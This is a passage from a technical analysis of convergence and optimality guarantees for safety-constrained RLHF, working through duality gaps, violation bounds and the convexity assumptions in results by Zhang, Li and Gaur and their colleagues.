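The gap bound holds because $D(\hat\lambda)$ is at least $J(\pi^*)$, and the violation bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. When $\hat\lambda$ is close to $\lambda^*$, the Gibbs policy's violation is small, and the remaining violation depends on $k$.

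Because of the square root, the last term of the violation bound is small only when $k$ is much smaller. With $w=1$, keeping that term to at most 0.05 requires $k$ to be at most 0.005, so at $\beta=0.05$ the network's Lagrangian must be within 0.00025 of the highest possible value. In the two-prompt example, $k$ is about 4.5 near the critical multiplier, and the violation bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

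Zhang and colleagues report that their method was effective on two collections of human preference comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Comparing different ways of training the same network can show which method optimises it better, but it can't reveal the parametrisation gap, because every method shares it.

### Which parts can be measured

A developer could estimate several of these quantities for a particular model, taking the fitted rewards as given. The slack in Slater's condition is the easiest to estimate, because scoring a very cautious model's answers gives a lower bound on it.

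The divergence $k$ is harder to estimate, but the definition of the dual function gives

$$\beta k = D(\hat\lambda) - L(\hat\pi,\hat\lambda).$$

Responses from the reference policy supply the first term, as in one-shot dualization, and responses from the trained network supply the second. The result combines the parametrisation gap with any remaining optimisation error, so it doesn't show whether the network is too limited or training stopped too early. The obvious ways to find out are to train longer or use a larger network.

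The gap bound also simplifies to

$$G(\hat\pi) \le D(\lambda) - J(\hat\pi) \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0.$$

This holds for any network, however it was trained, and doesn't require convexity or convergence. In the two-prompt example with $\lambda=\lambda^*=0.87$, it gives 0.214 for the reference policy, which is the true gap.

The estimate of $D$ is the weak point because it contains the logarithm of an average over reference responses. With a finite sample, the logarithm of the sample average is too low on average, and it can be much too low if a few rare responses have very high rewards. The certificate would then make the network look closer to optimal than it is.

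Checking the violation doesn't require such a comparison, because the threshold doesn't depend on what other policies can achieve. The held-out test of Chittepu and colleagues applies to any neural network. Limits on what the network can represent therefore matter most for claims about lost helpfulness.

### Convergence to a neighbourhood

Li and colleagues extend their last-iterate theorem for the optimistic method to networks by replacing each exact policy update with a natural gradient step. This step rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how much a change in the weights affects the policy, measured by a local approximation to the KL divergence.

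The corollary assumes bounded rewards and a closed, convex set of allowed weights. Some network must clear the threshold with slack, and every network in the class must give every response a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. A change in the weights must change the log-probabilities by at most $C$ times as much, on average over responses. The weights after each step must be within $\epsilon$, on average, of those that an exact step would give.

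Let $\pi_\Theta$ again be the best policy in the class that meets the constraint. For one constraint, the corollary states that

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\Theta\|\hat\pi_t)] + (\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t)^2 \le A\,\omega^{t-1} + \frac{2(1-\omega^t)}{1-\omega}\,g,$$

where $\lambda^*$ now means the optimal multiplier for the network, and

$$g = \Big(M + (\eta+\beta)\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2C\epsilon}{p_{\min}}} + (\eta+\beta)\Big(1+\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)\frac{C\epsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

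$M$ is an upper limit on the size of the combined reward. The first term on the right-hand side of the bound shrinks toward zero with training. The second approaches $2g/(1-\omega)$, so the bound guarantees only that the final policy lies within a neighbourhood of that radius. The rate $\omega$ comes from the theorem for unrestricted policies, so the error in that theorem's proof also affects the corollary.

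Even if one accepts the rate, the radius is large. In the running example with one prompt, probabilities of A between 0.1 and 0.9, and $C=1$, $M=2$ and $\eta=3$, an error of one millionth per step gives a radius of about 5. No policy in this class has a divergence above 1.03, so the bound doesn't exclude any of them. Reducing the radius to 0.02, which would limit the violation to 0.1, would require an error of about $2\times10^{-11}$ per step.

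For language models, $p_{\min}$ is the probability of an entire response, and the last part of $g$ grows as $1/p_{\min}^2$. If the least likely response has a probability of $10^{-1000}$, a radius of 0.02 requires $C\epsilon$ to be about $5\times10^{-2005}$. Li and colleagues write that large batches can make $\epsilon$ arbitrarily small, but sampling error normally falls with the square root of the batch size, so an error this small would take a batch of more than $10^{4000}$ responses. They also allow for filters that remove unlikely tokens, but these don't help enough, because even if every permitted token has a probability of at least 1%, a response of 100 tokens can still have a probability of $10^{-200}$.

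Much of this comes from the method of proof. The factors of $1/p_{\min}$ appear because the assumption limits the change in log-probability only on average, and the proof must allow for a policy that concentrates on the responses where the change is largest. If the limit held for every response separately, the divergence between the intended and the actual policy would be at most $C\epsilon$, and the same steps would give

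$$g = \Big(M + (\eta+\beta)\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)\sqrt{2C\epsilon} + 2(\eta+\beta)\,C\epsilon.$$

The requirement for $p_{\min}=10^{-1000}$ then becomes about $3\times10^{-16}$. This is still hard to meet, especially since $C$ would tend to grow with response length, but it no longer depends on the square of an extremely small number.

### Where the corollary needs convexity

A more basic problem is that the proof treats the set of policies as convex, but the corollary assumes only that the set of weights is convex. The original two-prompt network shows that the difference matters.

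If its weight is restricted to the interval from −3 to 3 and every natural gradient step is exact, all the stated assumptions hold with $\epsilon=0$. The radius is then zero, so the corollary implies convergence to $\pi_\Theta$, the best permitted policy, which here is the reference policy. The Lagrangian's derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero there only when the multiplier is about 0.265. But at that multiplier the reference policy is a local minimum of the Lagrangian over $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the Lagrangian. Linearising Li and colleagues' updates with $\eta=3$ shows that small errors grow by about 0.8% per step, so training moves away from the reference policy.

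The corollary therefore needs a further assumption, such as a convex set of policies, which would give the inequality that the proof uses. The set is convex when every response to every prompt has its own parameter, and also for the network that always treats both prompts alike, but generally not for a language model with shared weights.

The proof assumes that an exact natural gradient step finds the best policy in the class for that update. Li and colleagues show that this is correct when every response has its own parameter. Otherwise, the step relies on a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. The error $\epsilon$ also leaves out the resulting approximation error, which larger batches do not remove.

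### Which policy counts as optimal

Zhang and colleagues measure the performance gap against the best of all distributions, while Li and colleagues measure it against the best policy in the class. In the two-prompt example, the reference policy has a gap of 0.214 by the first standard and zero by the second, with zero constraint violation in both cases.

A claim that a network is near-optimal within its class can therefore mean very little. If a class contains only one policy, that policy is optimal within the class as long as it meets the constraint. Adding a second weight to the two-prompt network would raise the reference policy's gap within the class from zero to 0.214 without changing the policy's behaviour. The gap measured against all distributions doesn't depend on the class, so it is better for comparing networks of different sizes. The gap within the class is still useful for judging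 an optimiser, since no training method can find a policy that the network can't represent.

### Global convergence without convexity

Both approaches depend on optimising the network well. Li and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues' inner training problem is still non-convex in the weights when the multiplier is fixed, and that practical methods solve it only approximately. Repeating the training for every multiplier can also take a lot of computation.

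For RLHF without a safety constraint, *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and Pasupathy, 2024) claims the first convergence rate to a global optimum with neural policies. It treats reward learning and policy learning as two linked levels of one problem, because the policy determines which responses annotators compare. Its sample bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error, so halving the target error multiplies the bound by about 11.

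These analyses assume weak gradient domination instead of convexity. Under this type of condition, the gap to the best policy is at most a constant times the size of the gradient, plus a fixed remainder in some versions. Training can then stall only near the global optimum, or within that remainder of it.

The condition can be hard to satisfy even in the one-prompt example with a single weight. Without the constraint, a policy that gives A one time in a thousand has a gap of 0.96, but the objective's slope there is only 0.0013, so the constant must be above 700. As the probability of A approaches zero, so does the slope, while the gap stays near 0.96. So no single finite constant works unless one limits the weight or allows a remainder almost as large as the gap.

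If its assumptions held, a result like Gaur and colleagues' could justify the inner training step in a method like Zhang and colleagues'. It would not fix the failure of strong duality, which would prevent even a perfect optimiser from solving the original two-prompt example.
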